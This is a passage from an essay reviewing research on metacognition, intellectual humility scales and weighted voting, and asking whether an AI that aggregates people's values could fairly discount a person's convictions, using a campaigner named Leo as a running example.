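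It is less clear that agreement made people feel better informed. Each participant also saw a post on the other topic without comments. Disagreeing comments lowered people's sense of how much they knew compared with that post, while agreeing comments made no significant difference. This comparison is tentative because the two groups also differed slightly on the topic without comments. Dropout was also higher in one group, although the main result held when Frauhammer and Neubaum controlled for people's earlier opinions and how relevant they found the issue.

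If disagreement is what matters, Leo's fellow campaigners may just be sparing him the arguments that would make him doubt his knowledge, rather than inflating his sense of it. Either way, an AI that asked how well he understood rivers might get a different answer after a campaign meeting than after dinner with a sceptical aunt. Talking about morality may have a separate effect. Cao cites research in which discussing a controversial issue in moral terms seemed to make people more confident in their factual judgements, even false ones.

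*Rating our certainty* (2026) reports that rating their confidence makes people's beliefs more polarised. An AI that repeatedly asked Leo how sure he was might therefore push him further towards the view it was trying to assess.

### The Dunning–Kruger dispute

In *Unskilled and Unaware of It*, Kruger and Dunning (1999) tested students on humour, grammar and logic. On average, students in the bottom quarter scored at the 12th percentile but put themselves at the 62nd. Kruger and Dunning argued that these students lacked the skills they needed to recognise their own mistakes. The best students still rated themselves higher than the worst students rated themselves, so the popular claim that the least competent are the most confident, usually attributed to this paper, goes beyond what the study found.

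Critics argue that much of the pattern is a statistical artefact. Suppose everyone in a class puts themselves at the 65th percentile. The bottom quarter, who average about the 12th, will overestimate themselves by 53 points, and the top quarter, who average about the 88th, will underestimate themselves by 23. A graph of these results looks much like the famous one, although nobody in the class has more insight into their own ability than anybody else. Luck adds to the effect, because some people land in the bottom quarter after a bad day, and their reasonable estimates of their ability then look inflated.

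Gignac and Zajenkowski (2020) used methods meant to avoid these problems in *The Dunning-Kruger effect is (mostly) a statistical artefact*. They compared 929 people's scores on an intelligence test with their estimates of their own intelligence, and found little sign that low scorers judged themselves less accurately. Jansen, Rafferty and Griffiths (2021) reached a different conclusion in *A rational model of the Dunning–Kruger effect supports insensitivity to evidence in low performers*. They built the statistical effects into a model of how people judge their own scores, and tested it on large new samples of people who answered grammar and logic questions. The model fitted the data better when the researchers assumed that low performers were also worse at telling whether each of their answers was right.

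Low scorers tend to overestimate themselves, but researchers disagree about how much of this comes from a special lack of insight. The answer may depend on the skill, since people need to know the rules of grammar both to write correctly and to spot grammatical mistakes. It is less clear what the equivalent skill would be for deciding how much friendship should matter. An AI should not assume that Leo lacks insight into his ignorance just because he is ignorant.

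### Asking people to explain

People often think they understand how something works until they have to explain it. Fernbach, Rogers and colleagues (2013) applied this to politics in *Political Extremism Is Supported by an Illusion of Understanding*. They asked Americans about policies such as a flat tax and a cap-and-trade system for carbon emissions. Some participants had to explain step by step how a policy would produce its effects, and afterwards they rated their understanding lower and took more moderate positions. Listing reasons for a position did not have this moderating effect.

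In *Asking People to Explain Complex Policies Does Not Increase Political Moderation*, Crawford and Ruscio (2021) tried to repeat these findings in three preregistered studies of 306, 405 and 343 people. As before, explaining a policy made people think they understood it less well, but it did not make their positions more moderate. The effect on people's sense of understanding therefore looks fairly solid, while the effect on their views is doubtful.

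This failure to replicate does not mean that people were unreasonable. Someone may support a flat tax because she thinks it is fair that everyone pays the same rate. She can discover that she doesn't know how it would affect government revenue and still think it fair. Similarly, if Leo tried to explain how the campaign would clean up the river, he might realise that he didn't know where most of the pollution came from. He would then have a more accurate idea of his own knowledge, but he might care about the river as much as before. If an AI expected him to moderate his view and lowered g when he did not, it would be treating his commitment as a misunderstanding.

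### Which parts of a view have an answer key

All these tests depend on somebody knowing the right answer. Rollwage's team chose dots partly because political attitudes rarely have a right answer that researchers can look up. A view about how one's values should change usually has no known right answer either, although parts of it may.

The factual premises are the easiest to test. Leo may think a particular factory causes most of the pollution, or that similar campaigns usually succeed. An AI could check these beliefs and ask how sure he is of each. The test should include facts that count against the campaign, because Cao's results suggest Leo could do well on welcome facts and still do badly on unwelcome ones.

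Leo also makes predictions about himself, such as that he won't miss his band on Thursday evenings. These take longer to test, but he can write down now how sure he is and check later whether he was right. If he was 90 percent sure of each of ten such predictions and six came true, the AI would have reason to treat his next "90 percent" with caution. The AI should not simply replace that figure with 60 percent, since he may have been unlucky and may learn from his mistakes.

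Even accurate predictions can be hard to interpret. If Leo stopped playing and felt fine a year later, he would have been right that he would not miss music. But like Paul's vampire, he might feel fine only because he had come to want different things.

A person can also predict accurately while holding a poorly grounded view. Marta wishes she could stop despising her neighbours, but she expects that wish to be gone by the weekend. If it is, she predicted her own feelings well, but that doesn't show she was wrong to have the wish.

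The remaining belief is that the river ought to matter more to Leo than his friends do. Nobody can mark it right or wrong like a quiz answer, because even if moral facts exist, there is no agreed way to find them.

Psychologists can still study confidence in such judgements. In *Confidence in Moral Decision-Making*, Schooler, Okhan and colleagues examined how people become confident about choices between their moral values and their own interests, and defined confidence as the sense of having made the right decision. Such research can show where the feeling comes from, but not that someone has too much of it, because there is no accuracy to compare it with.

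Cao found only weak links between people's insight into different sets of facts, and the step from facts to values is larger. A person who is overconfident about facts may also be overconfident about values, but it would be safer for an AI not to assume this. It could instead correct Leo's factual beliefs and predictions, and then see whether he still wants to care only about the river.

### From a group to one person

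A real correlation across a group may still be of little use for judging one of its members. Suppose an AI knew that Leo was more dogmatic than most people and guessed from this that his metacognitive sensitivity was below average. With a correlation of about −0.12, as in Rollwage's study, such guesses would be right about 54 times in 100, compared with 50 for a coin toss. Even with a correlation of −0.5, which is large for psychology, they would be wrong about a third of the time.

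The same is true of differences between groups. If an AI picked one person at random from each of Frauhammer and Neubaum's groups, the person who had read agreeing comments would rate their own knowledge higher only about 56 percent of the time.

Small effects can matter when an organisation makes decisions about millions of people and only the average result is important. But discounting Leo's conviction is a decision about one person. If the AI based the discount on the average dogmatic person, it would penalise many dogmatic people who judge their own knowledge well.

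The AI could test Leo himself, but it would need a lot of answers. If he got six out of ten right, his true accuracy on such questions could plausibly be anywhere from about 31 to 83 percent. With 60 out of 100, the range would narrow to about 50 to 69 percent. Leo could answer a hundred questions about pollution and water levels in an afternoon, but to check a hundred predictions about life without his friends, he would first have to live that way for some time.

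## Intellectual humility scales: whether openness to error can be scored

A questionnaire about how readily Leo admits that he might be wrong would take a few minutes, far less time than testing his facts and predictions. Psychologists call this readiness intellectual humility and have developed more than a dozen ways to measure it, according to *Intellectual Humility* in the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science. If people with low scores usually held poorly grounded views, an AI could use the scores to set g, the discount on a person's meta-preferences.

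### What counts as intellectual humility

Researchers agree that intellectual humility involves recognising the limits of what one knows, but disagree about what else it involves. On the narrowest account, someone is humble about a belief if they recognise that it may be wrong and pay proper attention to gaps in their evidence and in their ability to judge it. This is different from low self-confidence. A student is being humble if she doubts her essay because she has read only one book on the subject, but not if she doubts it because she thinks she is stupid.

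Other researchers think that humble people also have to own their limitations. Haggard and colleagues took this approach in a questionnaire, described in *The Development and Validation of the Epistemic Vice Scale*, that covers whether people recognise how their limitations affect them and want to overcome them. A man who readily admits that he knows nothing about pensions, and never looks anything up, would be humble on the narrow account but not on this one.

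*The Development and Validation of the Comprehensive Intellectual Humility Scale* (Krumrei-Mancuso and Rouse, 2016) describes the view of the philosophers Roberts and Wood, who think a humble person cares so much about knowledge and truth that status and looking clever stop mattering. The paper defines intellectual humility as being aware that one can be wrong, without feeling threatened by it.

Leo would be humble on some of these accounts and not on others. He would happily look foolish at a public meeting if it helped the river, so he has little concern for status. But he does not think he could be wrong about the campaign, and he has not looked for evidence against it.

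### The main questionnaires

The General Intellectual Humility Scale, which Mark Leary and colleagues published in 2017, is the most widely used benchmark, according to Rudnev, Rodriguez de la Rosa and colleagues in *Measuring intellectual humility through situated behavior* (2026). People rate from 1 to 5 how well each of six statements describes them, such as "I accept that my beliefs and attitudes may be wrong" and "I reconsider my opinions when presented with new evidence". The consistency of people's answers ranged from 0.73 to 0.87 across several samples.

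Agreeing with an item always raises the score, so someone who agrees with everything gets full marks. The developers tried adding items that a humble person would reject, such as "I am rarely wrong", but these seemed to measure other qualities, like stubbornness and defensiveness.

Krumrei-Mancuso and Rouse wanted a broader measure. They started with 187 possible items, asked 18 experts to rate them, and ended up with 22 items in four groups. Agreeing with a reversed item lowers the score.

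| Part of the scale | Items | Example | Stability over one month |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independence of intellect and ego | 5 | "When someone contradicts my most important beliefs, it feels like a personal attack" (reversed) | 0.74 |
| Openness to revising one's viewpoint | 5 | "I am willing to change my opinions on the basis of compelling reason" | 0.59 |
| Respect for others' viewpoints | 6 | "I can respect others, even if I disagree with them in important ways" | 0.60 |
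| Lack of intellectual overconfidence | 6 | "My ideas are usually better than other people's ideas" (reversed) | 0.46 |

Answers to the whole scale had a consistency of between 0.82 and 0.88. Total scores were also fairly stable, with a correlation of 0.75 between students' scores a month apart and 0.70 between the scores of 40 other adults three months apart. The part about overconfidence, which comes closest to what an AI would need to know about Leo, was the least stable over a month.

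The developers of the general scale also objected that the comprehensive scale's total score mostly reflects respect for other people's views and only weakly reflects a lack of overconfidence. Someone who is polite but never doubts their own views could therefore score higher than someone who often doubts their own views but is rude.

Both scales cover a person's views in general, but an AI has to set g for one view at a time, and someone can be humble about gun control but not about vaccines. In *Holding specific views with humility* (2016), Rick Hoyle and colleagues developed a scale that people answer about a single opinion or belief. It worked in much the same way across the range of views they tested.

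Of the three scales, this one comes closest to what a weighting rule needs. An AI could ask Leo how humbly he holds his view that only the river should matter, without asking about his other views. But his answers would tell the AI only about his attitude to the view, not his reasons for it.

### What the scores predict

There is some evidence that people with high scores judge arguments better. The general scale's developers gave 396 adults one of two magazine-style articles in favour of flossing. The strong article relied on scientific evidence and dental experts, and the weak one on anecdotes from ordinary people. Humble people who rarely flossed rated the strong article's evidence 4.4 points higher than the weak article's, on a scale from 3 to 27. Among less humble people who rarely flossed, the gap was only 1.3 points, which could have been due to chance. Humility made no significant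 difference among regular flossers, and the overall pattern accounted for only about 1.5 percent of the variation in ratings.

To study how people react to opponents, the same team had 188 adults read an essay that praised religion, criticised it or did both. People with higher humility scores thought better of the critic's competence, warmth and ethics. They were also less certain of their own religious views, although humility accounted for only about 5 percent of the variation in certainty. They agreed slightly more with whichever essay they had read. Since the essays contradicted each other, this looks more like a general willingness to agree than good judgement.

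Bowes and Fazio (2024), in *Intellectual humility and misinformation receptivity*, pooled results from 27 papers and 33,814 people. People who scored higher on intellectual humility were less likely to believe conspiracy theories, fake news and pseudoscience, with a correlation of −0.15. The correlation was 0.13 with intentions such as planning to get vaccinated, and 0.30 with behaviour such as investigating doubtful news stories or taking precautions against Covid-19. Bowes and Fazio also cite research in which humbler people were less likely to claim familiarity with topics that do not exist.

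Prike, Holloway and Ecker (2024), in *Intellectual humility is associated with greater misinformation discernment and metacognitive insight*, found that humbler people were better at telling true claims from false ones and had more insight into their own accuracy. They were not simply more inclined to call things false, which matters because someone who doubted everything would also believe few conspiracy theories.

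These results are encouraging but modest. A correlation of −0.15 means that differences in humility account for about 2 percent of the variation in how much misinformation people believe. The research also concerns news, health and other people's opinions, so it does not show that humble people have better reasons for wanting to change their own values.

### Why a humble person may score low

People who are aware of their failings may underrate their humility, and arrogant people may sincerely believe that they are open to correction. Rudnev and colleagues call this the humility paradox. For example, a careful judge who remembers three cases last year in which she should have reconsidered her opinion might give herself a 3 on an item about reconsidering opinions, while a colleague who made the same mistakes without noticing might give himself a 5.

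One item on the comprehensive scale has a related problem. People lose points if they say that a belief they are really confident about is very unlikely to be wrong, even though this is true for a well-calibrated person.

People may also answer in ways that make them look good. The comprehensive scale correlated with a measure of this tendency at 0.22 and 0.15 in two samples, while the general scale correlated at only 0.03. The participants had little to gain from a high score, and might have answered differently if an AI had been using the results to decide how much their views counted.

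Scores may also be a poor guide to how people behave in an argument. In *Using self-affirmation to increase intellectual humility in debate*, participants filled in the comprehensive scale and took part in group discussions, which researchers coded for intellectual humility. The four parts of the scale were almost uncorrelated with this behaviour, with correlations ranging from −0.07 to 0.05.

It is also unclear what a total score represents. *Metacognitive and Interpersonal Intellectual Humility Are Asymmetrically Associated with Well-Being* (2026), by the psychologist Prinzing, separates appreciating the limits of one's own knowledge from appreciating other people's knowledge. PsyPost reported the main result in *Two forms of intellectual humility have opposite links to mental health*. According to the article, all the reasons Prinzing found to expect humble people to be happier concerned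 their attitude to others, while the reasons to expect them to be less happy concerned their attitude to themselves. Two people with the same total could therefore be humble in different ways, and only the attitude to oneself bears directly on whether Leo has noticed the gaps in his knowledge.

The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science cites work by Costello and colleagues that questions what self-reports of humility measure. In 2025 Costello's team found no reliable link between people's humility scores and how well their confidence matched their accuracy. This is hard to reconcile with the result Prike's team reported, and the link may depend on which scale and which test of insight researchers use.

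Comparing people from different cultures is harder still. Psychologists developed most of the scales with people in rich Western countries. When Rudnev's team interviewed villagers in rural Honduras, many struggled with numerical ratings and disliked talking about "disagreements". The team switched to yes-or-no questions about "differences in opinion". Even then, they had to correct for the villagers' tendency to give similar answers to every question. Without the correction, villagers appeared no humbler when they recalled being wrong than when they recalled being right.

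Scores on the general scale may also predict different behaviour in different political groups. In the United States, average scores were similar for Republicans, Democrats and independents. But when people read about a politician who had changed his position, Republicans with higher scores judged him more favourably than other Republicans did, and scores made no such difference among Democrats or independents.

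### Asking what people did

Rudnev's team tried to avoid the humility paradox by asking about specific events. Participants recalled three recent disagreements: one of their own choosing, one in which they had been wrong and one in which they had been right. For each, they reported whether and how much they had done six things, such as listening carefully to the other person. The team tested this method with 357 English speakers and 236 Spanish speakers in the United States, and with 2,567 people in Honduras.

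Among the English speakers, scores on the new measure correlated at only 0.28 with scores on the general scale. People who describe themselves as open-minded may therefore remember behaving quite differently on a recent occasion. Scores on the new measure were unrelated to wanting to look good, but the measure still relied on people's memories of their own behaviour.

Most of the variation in the American samples was between different occasions in the same person's life. Stable differences between people accounted for 26 percent among English speakers and 19 percent among Spanish speakers, compared with 44 percent in Honduras. An AI that watched Leo in one argument would therefore learn much less about Leo in general than about how he behaved in that argument.

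In all three samples, people recalled behaving more humbly when they had been wrong than when they had been right. This makes it harder to treat a lack of humility as a sign of poor grounding, because some people hold firm when they have good reasons to.

The Honduran results also show how a humility score could be unfair. Women reported slightly less humility than men, but they had more often recalled disagreements with people of lower status, such as their children. Both men and women tended to be humbler towards people of higher status, such as a boss or a parent. After the researchers controlled for the other person's status, the gender gap was no longer statistically significant. An AI that used the raw scores would have given women's views less weight partly because of whom they recalled disagreeing with.

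Friends and colleagues could rate Leo instead. *Development and validation of a multi-dimensional measure of intellectual humility* reports "adequate" agreement between people's self-ratings and ratings by people who know them. It also reports that the open-mindedness part of its scale helped predict an objective measure of humble behaviour. But friends can only see what Leo does, so they would notice if he interrupted people but not if he lay awake wondering whether the campaign was a mistake. Some studies have also found that people who know the same person disagree about how humble that person is.

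Behavioural tasks put everyone in the same situation. In one game for children aged six to eight, researchers counted how often the players passed a question on to someone who knew more. This avoids the problem of people flattering themselves, but it measures only one kind of behaviour on one occasion. A designer could build a version for Leo in which he either answered questions about water quality or passed them to a hydrologist. He might defer to her on phosphates and still refuse to listen to advice about whether he should keep seeing his friends.

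Researchers can also score what people say. Krumrei-Mancuso and Rouse describe a method in which trained coders rate interviews about social situations for signs of humility, and the coders' ratings agreed very closely. The encyclopedia lists machine coding as another option. A language model could rate everything Leo had written in a month at very little cost, but much of his current writing is campaign leaflets, where people rarely express humility. Before using such ratings, designers would need to show that they tracked how well grounded people's views were, which close agreement between two models or two coders would not establish.

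### How often a cut-off would be wrong

Suppose an AI uses a humility scale with a reliability of 0.8 and marks the lowest-scoring fifth of people as having poorly grounded views. A reliability of 0.8 means that random error accounts for 20% of the variation in scores. The comprehensive scale has an average of about 82 and a standard deviation of about nine points, so this error could plausibly move someone's score by up to eight points. The cut-off for the lowest fifth would be about 74, and a person just below it could really be average.

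A larger problem is that humility may be only loosely connected with how well grounded people's views are. Nobody has measured how strongly humility scores correlate with the grounding of people's views about their own values. A correlation of 0.3 is a generous guess, since it matches the one Bowes and Fazio found for behaviour and is twice the size of the one for false beliefs.

The table shows what would happen to the 200 people the AI marks if both scores and grounding follow a bell curve. In the top row, the scale measures grounding itself, with only random error. The other correlations already include random error.

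| Correlation between score and grounding | Marked people who are in the worst-grounded fifth | Marked people who are better grounded than average |
|---|---|---|
| 0.89 | 149 | 2 |
| 0.30 | 66 | 66 |
| 0.15 | 52 | 83 |
| 0 (marking people at random) | 40 | 100 |

With a correlation of 0.3, the AI would mark 66 of the 200 people in the worst-grounded fifth and miss the other 134. It would also wrongly mark about 13 percent of the 500 people whose views were better grounded than average, which is about as many people as it would mark correctly.

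A more reliable questionnaire would hardly help. Removing all the random error would raise the correlation from 0.30 to about 0.34, and the AI would still mark 62 people who were better grounded than average. The AI could avoid a cut-off by lowering g gradually as scores fell, but this would spread the mistakes over many more people, even though it made them smaller for people near the cut-off.

The woman who has worked on Leo's river for twenty years could easily be among the 66. If she answered the comprehensive scale honestly, she would say that listening to other people seldom changes her important opinions, because she has heard most of what they say about the river many times.

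### A humble person with a baseless view

Even a perfect measure of humility as a trait would describe a person, whereas g applies to one of that person's views. A retired teacher might listen to everyone and apologise when she is wrong, yet believe she should care less about her grandchildren because she read somewhere that strong attachments shorten people's lives. She would drop the idea if anyone gave her a good reason, but she has not mentioned it to anyone. Her openness makes the mistake easier to correct, but it does not make her view better grounded in the meantime.

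A surgeon interrupts his colleagues and thinks most of them are fools. He wants to care less about his work. After two heart attacks he spent six months at home, where he got to know his daughters and was happier than he had been in years. He would score badly on almost any humility scale, but he has good reasons for wanting this change and has tried out the life he wants.

The scale for specific views would deal with part of this problem. The surgeon might be arrogant about medicine and still admit that he could be wrong about how much work should matter to him. But the man who wants to be free of heroin would say that he is right to want to quit and that no argument will change his mind, so he would get a low score for a well-grounded view.

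Leo would also get a low score, and he might give the same answers. To tell the two men apart, an AI would have to look at their experience and reasons, and then it would have little use for the score.

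## Giving better-informed people more say: accuracy and fairness

Discounting Leo's conviction changes how much it counts relative to his music and his friends. An AI that acts for a whole town also has to decide how much Leo's views count relative to his neighbours'. It could apply a between-person discount, giving more weight to the residents who understand a matter best. The argument for this is that a group makes fewer mistakes on some questions if it listens more to the people who are usually right.

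### The best weights for independent judges

Suppose five people have to answer a yes-or-no question, such as whether a new filter would make the river safe for swimming. One of them, a hydrologist, gets 90 percent of such questions right. The other four each get 60 percent right. If everyone has one vote, the majority is right 78.6 percent of the time, so the group does worse than the hydrologist would on her own.

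Nitzan and Paroush (1982), in *Optimal Decision Rules in Uncertain Dichotomous Choice Situations*, and Shapley and Grofman (1984), in *Optimizing group judgmental accuracy in the presence of interdependencies*, set out the weights that make a group like this right as often as possible. Someone who is right with probability p should get a weight in proportion to

w = log(p / (1 − p))

The fraction p / (1 − p) is a person's odds of being right. The hydrologist's odds are 9 to 1, and everyone else's are 1.5 to 1. If people judge independently, and yes and no are equally likely to begin with, the combined odds of those who agree are the product of their individual odds. If the other four all disagree with the hydrologist, their combined odds are 1.5 × 1.5 × 1.5 × 1.5, or about 5 to 1. Her odds are higher, so the group should still follow her, although she will be right only about 64 percent of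 the time in such cases.

Logarithms turn this multiplication into addition, so the group can add up weighted votes. With natural logarithms, the hydrologist's vote has a weight of 2.20, while the other four have 0.41 each, or 1.62 together. Her vote therefore decides every question, and the group is right 90 percent of the time.

The best weights can divide influence among several people rather than put one person in charge. Shapley and Grofman describe a group in which two people are right 90 percent of the time and three are right 60 percent of the time. With equal votes, the group is right 87.7 percent of the time, less often than either of its two best judges alone. With the best weights, it is right 92.7 percent of the time. Under those weights, the two best judges decide when they agree, and a majority of the other three decides when they don't.

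Under the formula, someone who is right half the time gets a weight of zero, because a coin flip would do as well. *On the probability of the Condorcet Jury Theorem* (2021) points out that anyone who does worse than a coin flip gets a negative weight, which in effect reverses their vote. A woman who discovered that an AI had counted her vote for the other side would have an obvious complaint, even if this made the town's decisions more accurate.

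### When the AI is wrong about who knows best

The formula requires the AI to know how accurate each person is. Suppose the AI believes the hydrologist is right 90 percent of the time, but on this kind of question she is right only 60 percent of the time, like everyone else. The AI's weights let her decide alone, so the group is also right 60 percent of the time, compared with 68.3 percent under equal votes. Letting her decide is more accurate than equal votes only if her true accuracy is above about 73 percent.

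A smaller boost would be safer. If the hydrologist had three votes and the other four people had one each, she would decide every question unless all four disagreed with her.

| Rule | Group accuracy if she is right 90% of the time | Group accuracy if she is right 60% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| Equal votes | 78.6% | 68.3% |
| She has three votes | 89.0% | 63.6% |
| She always decides | 90.0% | 60.0% |

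Three votes capture most of the benefit if the AI is right about her and avoid some of the damage if it isn't.

The AI could easily be wrong if it relied on a short test. *Consistency of weighted majority votes* (2013) notes that the original result does not cover cases where someone must estimate people's accuracy from data. Suppose all five people are really right 60 percent of the time and each answers ten test questions. There is about a one-in-five chance that at least one will get nine or ten right and look like an expert.

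People's judgements may also not be independent. If four of Leo's fellow campaigners formed their opinion of the filter at the same meeting, their agreement is worth little more than one person's opinion. Shapley and Grofman suggest treating people whose judgements are correlated as a bloc with a weight of its own. That makes sense for finding out whether the river is safe. But people also get their values from the same parents, churches and universities, and an AI that treated a congregation of 300 as one bloc might give its members together little more say than one person outside it.

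### When people want different things

Nitzan and Paroush wrote about people with "identical objectives" who differ only in their ability to identify the best way of achieving them. One of their examples is a firm whose heads of production, marketing and personnel have to make a decision together.

Residents of a town often have different objectives. Ana wants quiet streets and Ben wants lively ones, and neither is mistaken about what they want. Some residents will be better judges than others of whether closing the bars at ten would let Ana sleep, so the formula applies to that question. But there may be no right answer for p to refer to when the question is whether Ana's sleep matters more than Ben's evenings. If there are moral facts, p exists, but there is no agreed way to measure it.

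Shapley and Grofman considered the objection that competence might have no clear meaning. They replied, in part, that where no choice is correct in itself, the group could define the correct choice as the one a majority of an infinitely large population would make. This definition works if the aim is to find out what most people want, but it cannot justify giving more say to people with unusual insight, because it counts anyone who disagrees with that majority as wrong.

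Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, argue that current methods of combining preferences treat people's judgements of whether something meets a particular standard as their overall preferences. A resident might judge that a plan meets the town's noise rules and still hope that it fails. Weighting by accuracy could make sense for her judgement but not for her hope. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues would rather AI systems follow norms that people with different values have agreed on. Residents who expected a discount to reduce their say would have little reason to agree to it.

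### Weighting experts by questions with known answers

Shapley and Grofman also replied that a group could measure competence from people's track records. The mathematician Roger Cooke developed this idea into a method that governments and researchers have used for nuclear safety, food poisoning, volcanoes and melting ice sheets.

The experts first answer test questions from their own field, to which the researchers know or will soon know the answers but the experts do not. For each question, an expert gives a middle estimate and a range that should contain the true value 90 percent of the time. In one study, the US Centers for Disease Control asked 48 experts how many of 11,277 samples of raw ground beef had tested positive for salmonella in 2016. The answer was 200, and the experts' middle estimates averaged 533.

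Each expert then gets two scores. The first, statistical accuracy, measures how plausible the true values would be if the expert's ranges were right. An expert whose 90 percent ranges miss seven answers out of ten would score very low. The second, informativeness, is higher for narrower ranges, since anyone can capture the true value by giving a wide enough range. The method multiplies the two scores to get each expert's weight, but usually gives no weight to experts whose accuracy is below a cut-off. It then uses the weights to combine the experts' answers to the questions that matter.

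Cooke, Marti and Mazzuchi (2020), in *Expert forecasting with and without uncertainty quantification and weighting*, examined 49 studies with 530 experts. About three-quarters of the experts failed a standard test of statistical accuracy. They weighted the experts by their performance on 80 percent of the test questions, then scored the combined answers on the rest. Performance weights beat equal weights in 42 of the 49 studies, which would happen less than once in five million times if there were no difference between them. The performance-weighted answers were slightly less statistically accurate than the equally weighted ones but much more informative.

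The differences in accuracy between experts were also more than luck. If luck alone explained them, randomly swapping answers between the experts on a panel should not have mattered. But in 20 of the 49 studies, the experts' average accuracy was higher than in 95 percent of the scrambled panels, when chance alone would produce two or three such studies.

Much of the improvement, however, came from asking experts how unsure they were, which doesn't reduce anyone's weight. Averaging the experts' middle estimates gave typical errors 65 percent larger than performance weighting did, and 46 percent larger than combining their full ranges with equal weights did. Combining the full ranges with equal weights therefore gave errors only about 13 percent larger than performance weighting did.

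Other researchers have been less impressed by the weights. *Cross validation for the classical model of structured expert judgment* (Colson and Cooke, 2017) reports that Clemen found performance weights won in 9 of 14 earlier studies, which could have been chance. Lin and Cheng found a significant advantage in 28 studies, but not when they extended their analysis to 40. Colson and Cooke think these tests, which removed one question at a time, were biased against performance weighting. Cooke invented the method, so he is not a neutral judge, but his more recent data are better than what his critics had.

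There is much stronger evidence that the method improves a group's answer than that it reliably ranks the group's members. In a study of ice sheets with 20 experts and 16 test questions, Cooke and colleagues recalculated the weights using every possible set of 13 questions. Eight experts received some weight at least once. For seven of them, the weight ranged from nothing to all of it, depending on which three questions the researchers left out. That may be tolerable for a panel estimating sea levels, whose members lose nothing when their weight falls to zero, but a resident would lose a great deal if their values counted for nothing because of the choice of three questions.

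Cooke wrote in the magazine Resources that good forecasting does not correlate with citations or status. An AI that followed his method would not give people more say for being professors, even though it would be easier to base weights on credentials.

### What could serve as test questions for values

To adapt Cooke's method to values, designers would need test questions that have known answers and resemble the decisions people disagree about. The choice of questions would matter a lot. In *Scoring rules and performance, new analysis of expert judgment data*, Nane and Cooke (2024) found that differences between questions in the ice sheet study explained about 55 percent of the variation in where the true values fell within experts' ranges, while differences between experts explained less than 2 percent.

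Questions about the river have known answers, but a chemist who works for the factory could answer them all correctly without caring what happens to the fish.

If a woman predicts her own feelings accurately, the AI has good reason to trust her plans for her own life, but not to give her preferences more weight than her neighbour's.

Another option is to test people on moral questions that almost everyone now agrees about, such as whether slavery is wrong. Nearly everyone would pass, mostly because of when and where they were born. If officials had written a test like this in the 1780s, it would have marked Bentham wrong on some questions that he got right by today's standards.

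A consistency test can assess moral judgment without assuming which verdicts are right. If someone's verdict on a moral case depends on which other case they read first, something irrelevant has influenced them. People who resist such influences might deserve more trust. Moral philosophers seem likely to do well, since they spend years comparing cases like these.

### Philosophers and the order of cases

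Schwitzgebel and Cushman (2015), in *Philosophers' biased judgments persist despite training, expertise and reflection*, tested 497 people with graduate degrees in philosophy and 921 with graduate degrees in other subjects. Everyone judged two versions of the trolley problem, a puzzle about killing one person to save five. In one version, Switch, someone diverts a runaway boxcar onto a side track, where it kills one person. The other version was either Push, in which someone shoves a hiker in front of the boxcar, or Drop, in which a lever drops the victim through a trapdoor.

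Most people think pushing the hiker is worse than flipping the switch, but which case participants saw first made a large difference to their ratings. Of those who saw Switch first, 24 percent rated the two cases morally the same, compared with 45 percent of those who saw Push first. Many who had just condemned pushing then judged flipping the switch more harshly too. The effect was about the same size for philosophers as for other participants.

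Wording had an even larger effect. Participants chose between a programme that would certainly save some people from a disaster and a riskier one that might save everyone or no one. Among the philosophers, 32 percent chose the risky programme when the question described the outcomes as lives saved, and 79 percent chose it when the question described the same outcomes as deaths. For the other academics, the figures were 43 and 83 percent.

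Schwitzgebel and Cushman also found that philosophers who said they were experts on these problems were not immune, and neither were those who said they already had a stable opinion. Among professors specialising in ethics, the share who rated the two trolley cases the same rose from 26 to 56 percent when Switch came second, compared with a rise from 42 to 52 percent among other philosophers, though chance could explain the difference between the groups. Half of all participants were told to consider other ways of describing the case and had to wait 15 seconds before answering. This didn't help either, though 15 seconds is a short time for reflection.

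Views about what one ought to value are closer to general principles than to verdicts on trolley cases, and the evidence about principles is less clear. An earlier study, *Expertise in Moral Reasoning?* (Schwitzgebel and Cushman, 2012), found that the order of the cases also affected which principles philosophers later endorsed. For example, it changed how many accepted that killing someone as a means to an end is worse than killing someone as a side effect. The 2015 study did not find this effect again.

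In *Intuitive Expertise in Moral Judgments*, Horvath and Wiegmann later tested five kinds of framing on moral philosophers and laypeople. Framing influenced both groups, with no statistically significant difference between them. The philosophers may have been less affected by framing in one case, about a man who could save five swimmers by luring a shark towards a fisherman. Laypeople's answers depended on whether the question mentioned the swimmers being saved or the fisherman being killed, while the philosophers' answers did not change significantly. But the effect on laypeople would not be significant after correction for the number of cases tested.

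These experiments are relevant to Wei Dai's remark that he would worry less about an AI that used William MacAskill's meta-preferences. Philosophers know more arguments than other people and may have better ideas about how to reflect, which is what Dai had in mind. They could also be more reliable about real decisions than about hypothetical boxcars. But their training seems to make little difference on the one kind of test that doesn't require knowing the right answers, so an AI that gave their values extra weight would be relying on an advantage that nobody has measured.

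### Plural votes and the right to a competent decision

Even with a good test, people might have reason to object if it made their views count for less. Political philosophers have long argued about a similar question. In *Considerations on Representative Government* (1861), John Stuart Mill proposed giving nearly every adult a vote and better-educated people more than one. He suggested using occupation and university degrees as rough evidence of education, and letting poor people earn extra votes by passing an examination. He also wanted to limit the extra votes so that educated voters could never outvote everyone else put together. The hydrologist's three votes are similarly limited, because the other four can overrule her if they all agree.

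Jason Brennan makes a more recent case for rule by the knowledgeable in *Against Democracy* (2016). He compares voters to jurors. A defendant would have a serious complaint if a jury convicted him without listening to the evidence, and Brennan thinks citizens have the same complaint when ignorant voters choose their government. He concludes that people have a right to competent decisions, and considers giving extra votes to people who pass a test of basic political knowledge.

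David Estlund replies in *Democratic Authority* (2008) that knowing better does not give someone authority over others. A doctor may know how much exercise her neighbour needs, but she has no right to order him to do it. Brennan answers that he needs only the weaker claim that incompetent people have no right to impose their decisions on others, not the claim that experts have a right to rule.

That answer is fairly convincing for juries, but it does not carry over easily to an AI that combines people's values. When Ana tells the AI that she wants to sleep, she is more like the defendant than a juror, because the decision will affect her own life and she is not deciding Ben's fate. Giving her wish less weight because she failed a test would be like taking a patient's pain less seriously because he knows no medicine.

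Brennan's argument is stronger for preferences about how other people should live. If Leo wants everyone in town to give up their cars for the river, he is asking the AI to impose this on his neighbours, and they can reasonably ask whether he is well informed. An AI could therefore hold such preferences to a higher standard than preferences about a person's own life. But many preferences are about both, such as Ana's wish for quiet on the street she shares with Ben.

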